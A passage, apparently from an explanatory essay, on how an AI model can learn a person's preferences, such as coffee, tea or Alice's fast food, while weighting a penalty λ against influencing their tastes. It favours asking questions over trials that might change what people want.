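| Serve coffee for two weeks | 0.46 | 0.10 | **0.46** | 0.16 | −1.54 |

The two-week trial is best when influence carries no penalty. The news about the machine is better once λ is above about 2.3, and above about 14 the assistant should just keep taking orders, even though it will never find out what happened.

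Someone has to choose λ, because no experiment can determine it. Influence is also hard to estimate. The company would need a randomised comparison like the one for the assistant's suggestions, and would have to check people's tastes some time later. Only changes of taste should count as influence, since helping someone learn that the machine had a fault doesn't harm them. But then the assistant must already be able to separate learning from change to estimate the influence of the questions it uses to separate them. It could start with a rough estimate from group experiments, or count every lasting change in behaviour as influence, which would make it too reluctant to inform people.

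How much risk of changing someone's preferences is acceptable also depends on what the assistant will do with the answer. The assistant will probably serve tea tomorrow whether the person learned something or their preferences changed, so finding out isn't worth even a small risk of altering their taste. Alice's assistant needs to know because the answer determines whether it should order the fast food. Serving her burgers for two weeks to see what she chooses afterwards would be a bad test, because it could change what she wants. Asking whether her doctor has told her anything new is unlikely to do that.
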